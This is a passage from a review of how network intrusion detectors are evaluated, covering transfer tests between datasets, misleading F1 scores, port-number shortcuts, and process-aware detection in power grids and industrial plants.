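The negative findings deserve more trust than the positive ones. Both sets of language models scored generously, so a technique they did not find in a dataset is probably missing from it. For example, they found no trace of administrative shares in any of the five energy datasets, so a power company would have to record such traffic itself or hire testers to produce it. A partial or indirect label is only a reason to examine the dataset more closely.

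The weights from the attack relevance method can also serve as a first draft of the frequency column in a sector threat profile, though they don't measure harm. The analyst should read the list of groups that the keywords picked out and delete any that were matched by mistake, which takes an hour or two.

The five questions work better as a checklist than as a summed score. Someone who has opened the files should answer the first question before the others and, if the answer is yes, note the number of records. If the answer is no, the dataset does not cover the technique, whatever protocols it records. In that case, the other answers show what the dataset could still supply, such as normal traffic over the right protocol, to which testers could add the missing attack.

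Some reviewers avoid giving a single sector score. Goldschmidt and Chudá list each dataset's properties separately and leave readers to decide which ones matter at their site. Termanini and colleagues do add up marks, on a scale of 0 to 15 for realism, attack diversity, class balance, documentation and reproducibility, but they don't claim to measure fit with a sector. Their separate documentation checklist gives a dataset one point for each of seven items its makers describe, including the protocols, the labelling method and the number of records. Two people filling it in should reach nearly the same total, which is less likely with scores for sector match. Termanini and colleagues advise pairing a realistic dataset with one that others can easily reproduce, which a power company could do without a formula.

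## Testing a detector on a network it has not seen

A match score describes a dataset, but a buyer wants to know whether a detector trained on that dataset works on other networks. Testers measure this with a transfer test, in which they train the detector on data from one network and run it, without retraining, on data from another. Few researchers publish such tests, and most of the results are poor. Some published figures also make a useless detector look better than it is, so a buyer should check how they were calculated.

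### How to run a transfer test

A hospital can test in five steps whether a detector trained on a public dataset would work on its own network.

1. Choose features that both recordings contain, and compute them with the same software if the raw packets exist, because two programs can cut the same traffic into different flows. If one recording lacks a field, drop the field from both. Leave out addresses and timestamps.
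2. Train on the public dataset and then freeze everything, including the scaling of numbers, the codes that stand for protocols, and the threshold for raising an alarm. Adjusting any of these with labelled data from the second network is a form of retraining.
3. Measure a home score with the same reduced features. Without it, nobody can tell how much of a drop comes from the new network and how much from the discarded features.
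4. Run the frozen detector on the second network's traffic in its natural mix, and record recall and the false positive rate separately, for each type of attack.
5. Repeat with other target networks and with several training runs.

Randomly dividing flows between training and test sets can inflate a detector's score on the network it was trained on, because one attack can produce thousands of nearly identical flows and some will land in both sets. Holding back whole attack campaigns is safer, because the detector then never trains on any part of the attack it has to find.

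Recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate. A program that raises alarms at random on 60% of traffic catches 60% of attacks, but its false positive rate is also 60%. A detector has learned something useful only if its recall is well above its false positive rate. Neither rate depends on the proportion of attacks in the traffic, so testers can compare them across datasets.

Most published tests report the F1 score instead. Its formula is:

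F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 stays low unless both precision and recall are high. With a precision of 0.07 and a recall of 0.98, the ordinary average is 0.53 and F1 is 0.13. F1 depends on the share of traffic that is malicious, because precision does. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the attack share, so its F1 is twice the attack share divided by one plus the attack share. That gives 0.10 when 5% of the traffic is malicious, 0.67 at 50% and 0.88 at 78%. An F1 of 0.67 can therefore be worthless, so a detector's F1 is best compared with the score from flagging everything in the same traffic.

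### Four small models on two unfamiliar networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, ran one of the most complete transfer tests on industrial and other connected devices. They trained four models on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed recording with 14 kinds of attack. Each model takes up less than 8 kilobytes, small enough for a cheap gateway. The models are a decision tree, a plain neural network, a convolutional network (CNN) that looks for patterns in neighbouring inputs, and a recurrent network (LSTM) that reads its inputs in order.

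The researchers then ran the models, unchanged, on two other recordings. Gotham 2025 covers 104 connected devices, and 10.6% of the sample is attack traffic. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 comes from an industrial control testbed, and its attack share is 7.3%. The paper does not report false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its accuracy, recall and attack shares.

| Model | F1 at home | F1 on Gotham | Recall and false positive rate on Gotham | F1 on WUSTL | Recall and false positive rate on WUSTL |
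|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 57% and 56% | 0.134 | 98% and 99% |
| Plain neural network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 58% and 36% | 0.104 | 74% and 99% |
| CNN | 0.971 | 0.192 | 46% and 39% | 0.102 | 73% and 98% |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.275 | 61% and 34% | 0.093 | 67% and 99% |
| Flagging everything | | 0.192 | 100% and 100% | 0.136 | 100% and 100% |

On Gotham, the decision tree did no better than chance. The LSTM and the plain neural network learned something that carried over, but a detector that flags a third of harmless traffic is unusable at any realistic attack share. On WUSTL, all four models scored below the program that flags everything, because they flagged almost all harmless traffic and a smaller share of the attacks. Reversing the LSTM's predictions would have given a recall of about 33% with a false positive rate of about 1%, but knowing to reverse them would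 require labelled data from that network.

The differences between the models are less reliable than their general failure. Hakim and colleagues recommend the LSTM for a network like Gotham and advise against the CNN under any condition. But when they trained each model five times, the LSTM and the plain network averaged almost the same F1 on Gotham (0.254 and 0.252), and the CNN averaged slightly more, 0.277, with large swings between runs. These results don't give a buyer good reason to choose one architecture over another.

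Hakim and colleagues also argue that testing on balanced samples, as many researchers do, can reverse which network looks harder. Every model had a higher F1 on Gotham in their natural samples and a higher F1 on WUSTL in their "balanced" samples. But the "balanced" samples were not balanced. The printed accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up about 10% of the Gotham sample, close to their natural share, and about 37% of the WUSTL sample. Flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.19 on the Gotham sample and 0.54 on the WUSTL one, so most of the reversal comes from the unequal attack shares. If both samples had equal numbers of attacks and harmless records, the same recall and false positive rates would put WUSTL ahead for the decision tree and the CNN, and Gotham ahead for the other two models. The broader warning about balanced samples still holds, since F1 on an artificial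 mix is a poor guide to performance on a real network.

### A shortcut in the port numbers

The three recordings share few fields, so the researchers kept only the ports, the transport protocol and four TCP flags, the bits that open, acknowledge, reset or close a connection. They sorted the source and destination ports into four categories each: none, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and higher. The models received 16 inputs per record, with no duration, byte count or packet count.

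WUSTL had even fewer of the models' input features because it contains no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues set those values to zero. Without flags, a record can take at most 64 forms (four categories each of source port, destination port and protocol), and a model must classify all records of the same form identically. In normal TCP traffic every packet carries at least one of these flags, so the zeros may have made all WUSTL traffic appear abnormal to models trained on Edge-IIoTset. Also, a record describes one packet in Edge-IIoTset and Gotham but a whole flow in WUSTL. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effect of the missing flags. The WUSTL result may therefore reflect the data conversion more than industrial networks themselves.

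The port categories were meant to remove a known shortcut. According to Hakim and colleagues, *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) showed that classifiers could reach high accuracy on CICIDS2017 from the destination port alone. In a laboratory recording, each attack goes to the ports that the team's scripts happened to use, so a model can memorise those ports without learning anything about the attack.

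Coarser categories did not solve the problem. The researchers applied SHAP, which estimates how much each feature affects a model's prediction, to the decision tree and the plain neural network. In both models the five most influential features were all port categories, which accounted for 83% of the total influence in the tree and 73% in the network. The tree relied most on whether a record lacked a destination port. Destination ports were missing from 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, the training dataset, but from only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

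About half of the training records are attacks, so attack records without a destination port make up about a fifth of the training traffic. ICMP, the protocol behind "ping" messages, has no ports, but it accounts for only 11.5% of that traffic. Nearly all the rest is TCP, which always has ports. Unless the two figures describe different samples, this suggests that the recording or its conversion lost the port numbers of many attack packets, and that the model learned to treat a missing port as a sign of attack.

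Hakim and colleagues conclude that coarser port categories moved the shortcut instead of removing it. Their evidence is consistent with this, but they don't report transfer scores with exact ports or with the port features removed, which would have settled the point. Removing ports is probably not enough to make a detector transfer well, since Bilal and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, left out all addresses and ports and still saw F1 fall by up to 30 percentage points between industrial datasets.

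Models can also learn shortcuts from features that look harmless. Campos noticed that models detected cross-site scripting in CICIDS2018 surprisingly well. In this attack, an intruder plants a script in a web page. The evidence is in the text of the request, which flow records omit. Campos suspects that the models learned the timing or size of the attack tool's traffic, in which case they would miss the same attack from another tool.

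### Retraining on local samples

The obvious remedy for a detector that fails on a new network is to retrain it on some of that network's traffic. Hakim and colleagues split their smaller Gotham sample in half, retrained the models on increasingly large portions of one half, and tested them on the other.

| Model | F1 before | F1 after 2,961 local records | F1 after 14,805 local records |
|---|---|---|---|
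| Decision tree | 0.170 | No improvement | 0.638 |
| Plain neural network | 0.264 | Little change | 0.289 |
| CNN | 0.19 | No improvement | No improvement |
| LSTM | 0.284 | 0.585 | 0.429 |

The decision tree recovered best, but it had an advantage because the researchers rebuilt it from scratch on the original training data plus the local records, while each neural network got only five more passes over the local records alone. The LSTM's score fell as it received more data, which the researchers think may be due to the way they reweighted attacks in each sample. They did not test that explanation or repeat the experiment on WUSTL.

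The experiment also assumes that a site has labelled attacks from its own network, which most sites lack. About 10% of the 14,805 local records, or roughly 1,500, are labelled attacks, and a hospital may have none unless it hires testers to stage them. Both halves of the Gotham sample came from the same recording, so the local attacks in training probably resembled those in the test more closely than last year's attacks on a real site would resemble next year's. Even the best result, 0.638, is far below the home score of 0.97.

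### Two office recordings from the same makers

Detectors lose performance when moved between CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018, even though the two datasets share their features and most of their attacks. But other results from Campos show that much of the loss appears even without a change of network.

A random forest reached an F1 of 0.997 on CICIDS2017 when the data was split at random, in line with the near-perfect scores in earlier papers. When Campos held back whole campaigns instead, the best F1 on the same dataset was 0.596. The table compares results from that stricter same-dataset test with those from the transfer test. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless traffic that raises no alarm. Random guessing scores 0.5 whatever the share of attacks in the data. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

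| Tested on | Model | Trained on the same dataset, other campaigns | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | Random forest | 0.680 | 0.658 |
| CICIDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.723 | 0.543 |
| CICIDS2018 | Random forest | 0.790 | 0.787 |
| CICIDS2018 | XGBoost | 0.680 | 0.617 |

The home column shows the best of the four tree depths that Campos tried. Moving to the other dataset lowered the random forest's score very little beyond the drop already seen on its home dataset. XGBoost's score fell more, and on CICIDS2017 it was close to chance. A drop from 0.997 to a poor transfer score thus combines the effect of removing the leak between training and test data with the effect of changing datasets. For the random forest, nearly all of the drop came from removing the leak.

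A detector can miss new attacks even on the network it was trained on. CICIDS2017 contains two password-guessing campaigns, one against file transfer and one against remote login. In the strict home test, a model that had to name the type of attack recognised only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows. Labelling errors also lower scores. In the strict test, XGBoost reached an F1 of 0.949 on the corrected version of CICIDS2017, against 0.596 on the original. Campos did not run the transfer test on the corrected data, so nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from bad labels.

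The F1 scores for this pair of datasets are misleading. The random forest scored 0.776 when trained on CICIDS2017 and tested on CICIDS2018, and 0.459 in the opposite direction. A detector that flagged every flow would score 0.73 on CICIDS2018 and 0.33 on CICIDS2017. The 2018 baseline is high because Campos discarded most of the harmless flows to reduce class imbalance, which left 58% attacks. The forest found 68% of the attacks in the 2018 data and 40% in the 2017 data, with false positive rates of about 11% and 8%. XGBoost's F1 of 0.813 for naming the attack type in CICIDS2017 is also misleading, because it came mostly from the harmless flows that make up 80% of the dataset. Its average recall across the classes was 0.286.

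Earlier researchers had reported similar failures. Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), in *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, trained four classifiers on one office dataset and tested them on three others. Hakim and colleagues summarise the result as near-perfect accuracy on the training dataset and chance-level performance on the others. Cantone's team traced the drop to anomalies in the datasets. Verkerken and colleagues (2022), whom Campos cites, tested four detectors that learn without attack labels, and all of them also lost performance when moved between CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018.

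### From office traffic to household and medical devices

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained models on the office network of UNSW-NB15 and tested them on the household and industrial devices of TON_IoT, and vice versa. They used the seven features the datasets share: duration, protocol, service, and the bytes and packets in each direction. The false positive rates below are calculated from their published scores.

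| Training and test data | Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | Random forest | 38% | 38% | 62% |
| UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | Logistic regression | 78% | 99.8% | About 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT | Naive Bayes | 26% | 5% | 2% |
| TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15 | Logistic regression | 38% | 46% | 76% |
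| TON_IoT to UNSW-NB15 | Naive Bayes | 37% | 3% | 4% |

Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, got its seemingly good F1 of 0.875 on TON_IoT by flagging nearly everything in a dataset where 78% of the records are attacks. Hossain and colleagues call it the best performer in that direction of transfer without mentioning this.

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the random forest had reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT, but with each dataset's full set of features. The paper gives no such score for the seven shared features, so the drop combines the loss of features with the change of network. The random forest also did worse than chance when trained on either dataset and tested on the other, which can point to a mistake in preparing the data. The researchers turned protocols and services into code numbers. If they coded each dataset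 separately, the number that meant TCP in one could have meant another protocol in the other. The paper does not make clear whether they did, which is a reason to keep the codes fixed in the hospital's test.

A healthcare test has a similar weakness. The doctoral thesis *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (Khatun, 2026) trained a neural network on CICIoT2023, a recording of traffic from 105 household and similar devices, and tested it on 146,436 flows from the medical dataset IoMT-TrafficData. It reports 100% recall, with accuracy and precision both at 51.78%. These results are possible only if the detector flagged every flow as an attack, and the F1 would then be 68.2%, not the 65.58% in the thesis.

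The false alarms that Khatun attributes to differences between household and medical traffic may have simpler causes in the experiment's set-up. The two datasets describe traffic with different features, such as packet rates in one and ratios of bytes in the other. Khatun reshaped the medical records to fit the model's input without describing any match between the columns, so the model may have received a byte ratio in place of a packet rate. Khatun also counted a flow as an attack whenever the model's confidence that it was harmless fell below a threshold, such as 70%, and unfamiliar input tends to lower confidence. The same network design reached 96.7% accuracy when Khatun trained it on flows from IoMT-TrafficData itself, so the medical traffic was not especially hard to classify. The result shows the risk of moving a model between incompatible features, but it cannot show how well household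 data prepares a detector for a hospital.

### Tests that never change the network

Some papers use the term "cross-dataset" for a test that involves no transfer. In *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity*, Debnath and Das (2026) present a detector for renewable-energy grids. They report 98.7% accuracy on CICIDS2017 and 98.2% on NSL-KDD, and treat the half-point gap as evidence that the detector generalises across networks. However, they trained a separate model for each dataset, and according to their table's caption, "Models are trained and tested on the same dataset."

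Debnath and Das show that one network design can learn CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD separately, which many designs can do. A model trained on CICIDS2017 could not take NSL-KDD records as input without further work, because the datasets have different features and Debnath and Das selected the 40 most informative ones separately from each dataset's training data. They also divided the flows at random, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test flows. Neither dataset contains traffic from a wind farm, solar plant or substation, which they partly acknowledge by listing the lack of real smart-grid data as a limitation.

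Khatun's thesis also reports results under the heading of cross-dataset evaluation, with 98.4% accuracy on CICIoT2023 and 65.8% on CICIIoT2025, a newer industrial recording. But Khatun trained the detector on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 30%, so the 65.8% is a poor score on a dataset the detector was trained on and does not measure transfer to an unseen network.

A buyer can check whether a detector was tested on an unseen network by asking which data the developer used to train it, scale its inputs and choose its features. If any labelled data came from the test network, the score does not show how well the detector works on a network it has not seen. High scores on several datasets do not show this either, because the developer may have trained a new model for each one.

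### Borrowed attacks and local normal traffic

Another approach is to use the site's own normal traffic and take only the attack traffic from other networks. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) developed this approach into a framework called XeNIDS in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They advise against moving a trained detector from one network to another because normal traffic varies so much, but they assume attacks vary less. A flood sends many small messages or fewer large ones in a short time whoever the victim is, and an infected machine contacts its controller regularly in any network.

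XeNIDS converts flow records from several datasets into a common format, separates harmless traffic from attacks, and recombines them. The harmless traffic for both training and testing always comes from one network. If the detector will be installed on that network, the false positive rate measured in testing should hold after installation. The attacks can come from the same network or others, and their types can be the same in training and testing or different. Apruzzese and colleagues count ten such combinations, and most earlier work had used two of them.

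One study tried three combinations of training and test data on six datasets. Detectors trained and tested on the same network got the usual high scores. When they were tested on attacks from networks absent from the training data, the results matched those of Pontes and colleagues, who had earlier trained a detector on CICIDS2018 and tested it on floods recorded in 2019. The clearest success came from adding attacks from the other networks to the training data, which greatly improved detection of attacks from those networks.

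This is encouraging for a hospital that can record its normal traffic but has no recorded attacks. However, the result is weaker evidence than it appears. The added attacks and the test attacks came from the same outside recordings, while all the harmless traffic came from the home network, so a detector could succeed by telling the recordings apart. To reduce this risk, XeNIDS tries to remove traces of the network and the recording software from each flow record, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe as the product of the communication itself, the network's characteristics, and the software's settings. They still advise users to check which features drive the results and, if possible, to launch real attacks against the installed detector, because high detection rates can create a false sense of security.

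A stricter version of their experiment would train on home traffic plus attacks from one outside network, then test on home traffic plus the same types of attack from a second outside network. XeNIDS allows this combination, though it was not one of the three demonstrated. If detection held up, the detector must have learned something common to the attacks from both laboratories.

### A change of sector or any change of network

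These tests show that a detector's good score on the dataset it was trained on does not predict its performance on others, but they give much less evidence about whether a mismatch between sectors causes the drop. CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018 both imitate office networks, so sector cannot explain the drop between them. Edge-IIoTset, Gotham and WUSTL all record connected or industrial devices, and models also failed when moved from one of these datasets to another. A power company therefore cannot assume that a detector will work on its network just because it was trained on industrial data.

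Only Hossain's team and Khatun trained a detector on one kind of site and tested it on another, and both changed too many other things to isolate the effect of the site. None of the tests used traffic from a working hospital, bank, ministry or power company. No team compared a well-matched training set with a poorly matched one on the same target, so the tests cannot show that a closer match helps.

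An experiment could separate the effect of changing networks from the effect of changing sectors. A team would train a detector on one office recording and test it on three targets with the same features and types of attack: held-back campaigns from the same recording, a second office, and a hospital. Suppose recall minus the false positive rate is 0.80 on the held-back campaigns, 0.50 at the second office and 0.20 at the hospital. Then moving to another network lowers the score by about 0.30, and the hospital's equipment and habits lower it by another 0.30. The team would need several offices and several hospitals, because two networks in one sector can differ as much as Gotham and WUSTL did. Attack types that are absent from the training data need a separate test, particularly in industrial plants.

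A hospital can already estimate a detector's false positive rate on its own scanners, pumps and staff by running the frozen detector on a recorded week of its traffic, provided that no intruder was active that week. Recall is harder to measure. The hospital would have to hire testers to launch the attacks in its threat profile, or borrow recorded attacks and accept that a high score may partly reflect traits of the network where they were recorded.

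## Testing detectors in industrial plants and power grids

A transfer test measures how well a detector handles unfamiliar traffic. In a plant or substation, the detector must also catch attacks that look familiar, because the most harmful message may look exactly like the ones operators send every day.

### Regular traffic and valid commands

Machines produce most of the traffic in a control network. Sensors report at fixed intervals, and controllers repeat the same short cycle all day. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) give this regularity as the reason anomaly detectors should suit plants better than offices, since an intruder's traffic should stand out when normal traffic hardly varies.

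Real plants may be less regular than that. In *No Need for Details*, Schuster and König (2024) describe control networks that carry several industrial protocols alongside ordinary office traffic, a mixture they consider too varied for hand-written rules. Radio links add more irregularity. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) simulated the same plant with wired and then wireless connections. On one link, packets arrived about 46 milliseconds apart either way, but a disturbed radio channel raised the standard deviation from 0.37 to 1.47 milliseconds. A detector trained on the wired timing could mistake a poor signal for an attack.

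The grid protocol IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104) has neither encryption nor authentication, as *Investigating Man-in-the-Middle-based False Data Injection in a Smart Grid Laboratory Environment* (2021) points out. A substation device therefore cannot verify that a command came from the control centre, and anyone who reaches the network can send one. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (Bader, Sen and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks by how much the attacker has to know. Flooding the network or replaying a message takes little knowledge of the grid, while what the paper calls a semantic attack takes enough to send plausible commands or false readings that do damage.

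Suppose two power lines supply a town, and either can carry the whole load. An operator can usually open the breaker on line B without cutting anyone's power. But when a repair crew has switched off line A, a command to open that breaker would black out the town. Suppose such a command arrives with the right length, from the control centre's address, over the usual connection, and names a real breaker. A detector that reads flow records would find nothing wrong, and neither would one that checks whether each message follows the protocol.

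A process-aware detector also tracks the state of the equipment. If the latest measurements show no power on line A and all 14 megawatts on line B, the detector can work out that opening B cuts the supply, and it raises an alarm. Engineers can write the rules for such checks. In *Distributed Intrusion Detection System using Semantic-based Rules for SCADA in Smart Grid*, Mohan, Ravikumar and Govindarasu (2024) wrote rules that check the meaning of DNP3 messages at a substation, and tested them on grid models in a laboratory at Iowa State University. A learning algorithm can also derive a rule from data, for example by finding that at least one of the two breakers was closed throughout months of normal operation. Both approaches will raise a false alarm when operators have a good reason to open both breakers, which is an argument for letting such a detector warn people but not block commands.

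### Withholding attacks from the training data

By 2022, researchers were reporting detection rates above 99% for industrial detectors. Kus and colleagues suspected that these scores were high because the detectors were tested on the same types of attack they had trained on. They tested three published detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) that draws a boundary between attack and normal records, and a neural network that reads packets in sequence. The dataset was recorded on a miniature gas pipeline with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. It holds 274,628 packets, of which about 22% belong to 35 types of attack in seven categories.

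The researchers removed one attack type at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured recall on the missing type. For some types, recall fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. They then withheld whole categories of attack. When they left out the 12 types that send malicious settings to the controller, the random forest's recall on those attacks dropped from 97.8% to 2.2%. Precision barely changed in any of these tests, so a buyer who checked only precision would have missed the drop in recall.

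The random forest still caught every attack that used unusual Modbus function codes (the numbers that tell a device what to do), because normal traffic never contains those codes. Of three attack types that send random false pressure readings, the detectors recognised the two with absurd values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, without having trained on them. They did much worse on the third, whose values mostly stayed within the normal range. Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned signatures of particular attacks and little about how the pipeline normally behaves. Their evidence comes from one small dataset and three detectors. They sent requests about four other papers to get more evidence, but received only one reply, a refusal, and could not reproduce the published results themselves.

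Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) used the same pipeline data to test how many attack examples a detector needs. The random forest reached a recall of 0.987 with all of the roughly 48,000 examples but only about 0.44 with 5,000, and no power company has thousands of recorded attacks on its own equipment. One attack with an unused function code took only three examples to learn, but a simple rule would also have caught it.

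Detectors that train only on normal operation avoid this requirement, but someone must still choose their settings. Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 combinations of settings for each of four such detectors on the water datasets SWaT, WADI and BATADAL. The simplest, MinMax, raises an alarm when a reading leaves the range seen in training, plus a margin. Its median F1 on SWaT was 0.80, close to its best of 0.82. TABOR, which also models how long the plant stays in each state, reached 0.79 at best, but its median was 0.15. Settings that worked well on one plant did no better than random settings on another. A published score may therefore depend on tuning with attack data that the operator doesn't have.

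Attacks that produce little traffic remain harder to detect. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) trained five detectors on normal traffic from a building-control testbed and tested them on six kinds of attack. The best two scored above 0.97 on precision, recall and F1 for high-volume attacks, but around 0.8 for tampering and false readings.

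Lenz and colleagues hoped that a language model would remove the need for settings. Running it on the whole SWaT dataset took more memory than a 96-gigabyte machine had. When they gave it one stage of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, except on the stage with the steadiest readings. They don't name the model, so it is hard to tell whether a stronger one would do better.

### Sherlock: simulated power grids

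No public dataset offered grids of realistic size for testing process-aware detection, so Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, used Wattson, a simulator with two parts. One calculates a grid's voltages and power flows, and the other runs a network of virtual computers that exchange genuine IEC 104 messages. When the simulated operator opens a breaker, Wattson recalculates the flows, and the next measurements change to match.

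Bader and colleagues checked the Wattson simulator against a low-voltage laboratory grid with two solar inverters, a battery and three loads. In both the laboratory and the simulation, an intruder intercepted the control traffic and ordered one solar inverter down to its minimum output. Power readings and message timing from 20 simulated runs closely matched those from the laboratory. The simulation did not reproduce brief dips of about 4 kilowatts that followed the injected commands in the laboratory, possibly because Wattson calculates only the settled state after a change, not the transition. The check is good evidence for the simulator's basic accuracy, but it covered a grid far smaller than any in Sherlock.

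| Grid | Distribution substations | Remote terminal units | Attack-free recording | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 32 | 12 hours | 17 |
| Semi-urban | 118 | 72 | 12 hours | 29 |
| Rural | 95 | 60 | None | 28 |

Wagner and colleagues describe the dataset as 35 days of grid behaviour. Demand and generation run 14 times faster than in reality, so it contains 60 hours of network traffic. Remote terminal units, the devices that report measurements to the control centre and carry out its commands, each report voltages, currents and power every 10 seconds. The simulated grid goes through 140 seconds of changing demand between reports, so normal readings may jump more from one report to the next than they would on a real grid.

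The recordings contain four types of attack, all from the final stage, when the intruder already controls something:

- In a denial of service, the intruder cuts terminal units off from the control centre.
- In an attack modelled on Industroyer, a captured terminal unit connects to another one and orders it to open breakers, in one case every three seconds until a substation goes dark.
- In "Drift Off", the intruder sits between a terminal unit and the control centre and slowly raises a reported voltage, in one case to 37% above normal, although nothing is wrong with the grid.
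- In "Control & Freeze", the intruder cuts a generator's output step by step while sending forged readings that continue the earlier trend. The readings from that generator look fine, so a detector has to notice that the power measured elsewhere no longer adds up.

Researchers trained and ran five published detectors on the Basic grid, using readings they extracted from copied traffic. Schuster and König object that, in their experience, most plants have no well-organised database of readings and suppliers' warranties stop operators from building one. Extracting readings from traffic removes the need for a database, but it requires unencrypted messages and a list of which number in each message belongs to which device.

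The first results were poor. Opening a breaker for maintenance changes the flows on nearby lines for a long time, and the detectors could not tell these changes from attacks. Wagner and colleagues then removed the measurements that had changed substantially between training and test. No operator could do this in advance, so the table shows what the detectors might achieve if they had the maintenance schedule.

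| Detector | Attacks found, of 18 | False alarms | Caused by routine events | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Invariant | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Seq2SeqNN | 7 | 10 | 0 | 150 seconds |
| SIMPLE | 16 | 33 | 33 | 81 seconds |
| GeCo | 15 | 94 | 30 | 76 seconds |

(The paper lists 17 attacks for this grid when it describes the data and 18 in the results, without explaining the difference.)

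PASAD and Invariant appear to have the fewest false alarms, but each raised one alarm that lasted for most of the test. Wagner and colleagues count an uninterrupted alarm once and credit a detector with detecting an attack only if an alarm starts during it. A detector that stays in alarm throughout the test therefore gets a very low false-alarm count but no credit for detecting attacks. Buyers comparing alarm counts should also ask what share of the time each detector spent in alarm.

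SIMPLE, which compares each reading with the extremes and rates of change seen in training, did about as well as the more elaborate GeCo. All of its false alarms came from routine events. The test contained only ten of these, which set off about three alarms each. In the Industroyer example, the intruder repeats the command to open the breakers every three seconds, so an alarm delayed by 76 seconds would probably come after customers had lost power.

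Wagner and colleagues draw six difficulties from these tests:

1. Real grids send hundreds or thousands of measurements, and some detectors struggled to train even on the smallest grid.
2. No training period covers every legitimate state, because weather, seasons, repairs and new wind turbines keep producing new ones.
3. Switching and maintenance look abnormal but should not cause alarms, or at least not long ones.
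4. A sensor at the control centre misses some communication, and an intruder can falsify what it receives, so a company needs several sensors without overloading the network between them.
5. An alarm should help staff find the source, since checking a substation may mean a long drive.
6. Process readings, network traffic and the devices themselves each reveal different attacks, so a grid needs all three kinds of detection.

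They published no results for the two larger grids. The Rural grid has no training data because they meant others to test how well detectors trained on the Semi-urban grid transfer to it.

### Data4Cyber: real solar, battery and load equipment

In *Data4Cyber*, Sen, Bader and colleagues (2026) recorded real equipment in a laboratory: a solar inverter, a battery, two banks of controllable loads, and the cables and meters connecting them. They used power supplies in place of solar panels so that they could replay the same solar profile. A controller sets how much the battery charges or discharges to use as much of the solar power on site as possible, and adjusts this when a price signal makes another choice cheaper. Measurements and commands travel over Modbus, and prices over MQTT.

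The team recorded one normal run and six attacks, each lasting about 30 minutes.

| Attack | What the intruder changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Commands to the solar inverter | Solar output departs from the plan |
| S2 | Commands to the battery | The battery charges or discharges without authorisation |
| S3 | Battery meter readings | The controller misjudges how full the battery is |
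| S4 | Load and solar readings | The controller makes the opposite charging decision |
| S5 | Load, solar and battery readings | The reported charge drifts away from the real one |
| S6 | The price signal | The battery follows false prices |

S6 is the hardest to see on the network because only the price is false. The Modbus commands and meter readings are not forged, and the controller works as designed. A list of forbidden commands would not help, but a detector could compare the price with another source or check whether the battery's behaviour makes sense given the real price.

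The dataset has 12,562 one-second records, 60% of them from attacks. Sen and colleagues ran twelve detectors on eight inputs: five power readings, two measures of the battery's charge, and the price. Seven detectors trained only on the normal run. The other five trained on labelled attacks and were tested on separate blocks of time. The last column of the table shows the F1 score a detector would get by flagging every record. This score is calculated from the attack share and, for the lower three rows, from the published precision, recall and false positive rates.

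| Detector | Trained on | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | Normal run | 100% | 64% | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| MinMax | Normal run | 59% | 47% | 0.620 | 0.75 |
| GeCo | Normal run | 52% | 11% | 0.654 | 0.75 |
| Naive Bayes | Labelled attacks | 79% | 48% | 0.813 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | Labelled attacks | 80% | 86% | 0.771 | 0.86 |
| SVM | Labelled attacks | 82% | 98.5% | 0.772 | 0.86 |

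Sen and colleagues write that Histogram and a second detector, SteadyTime, alarmed almost constantly. A false positive rate of 64% on 4,998 harmless records leaves about 1,800 without an alarm. That is the length in seconds of the normal run, which was part of the test although both detectors had trained on it. They seem to have raised no alarms during that run and an alarm for every second of the other six recordings. Their false positive rate on new traffic would then be 100%. If GeCo also raised no alarms on its training run, its rate on the remaining harmless records would be about 17% rather than 11%.

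The detectors trained on labelled attacks did no better. Four of the five, including the random forest and the SVM, flagged a larger share of harmless records than of attacks. Histogram has a higher F1 than GeCo, but GeCo is clearly more useful. Sen and colleagues see the most promise in process-aware methods like GeCo. Even GeCo flags at least one in nine harmless seconds, which is too many for any control room to work with.

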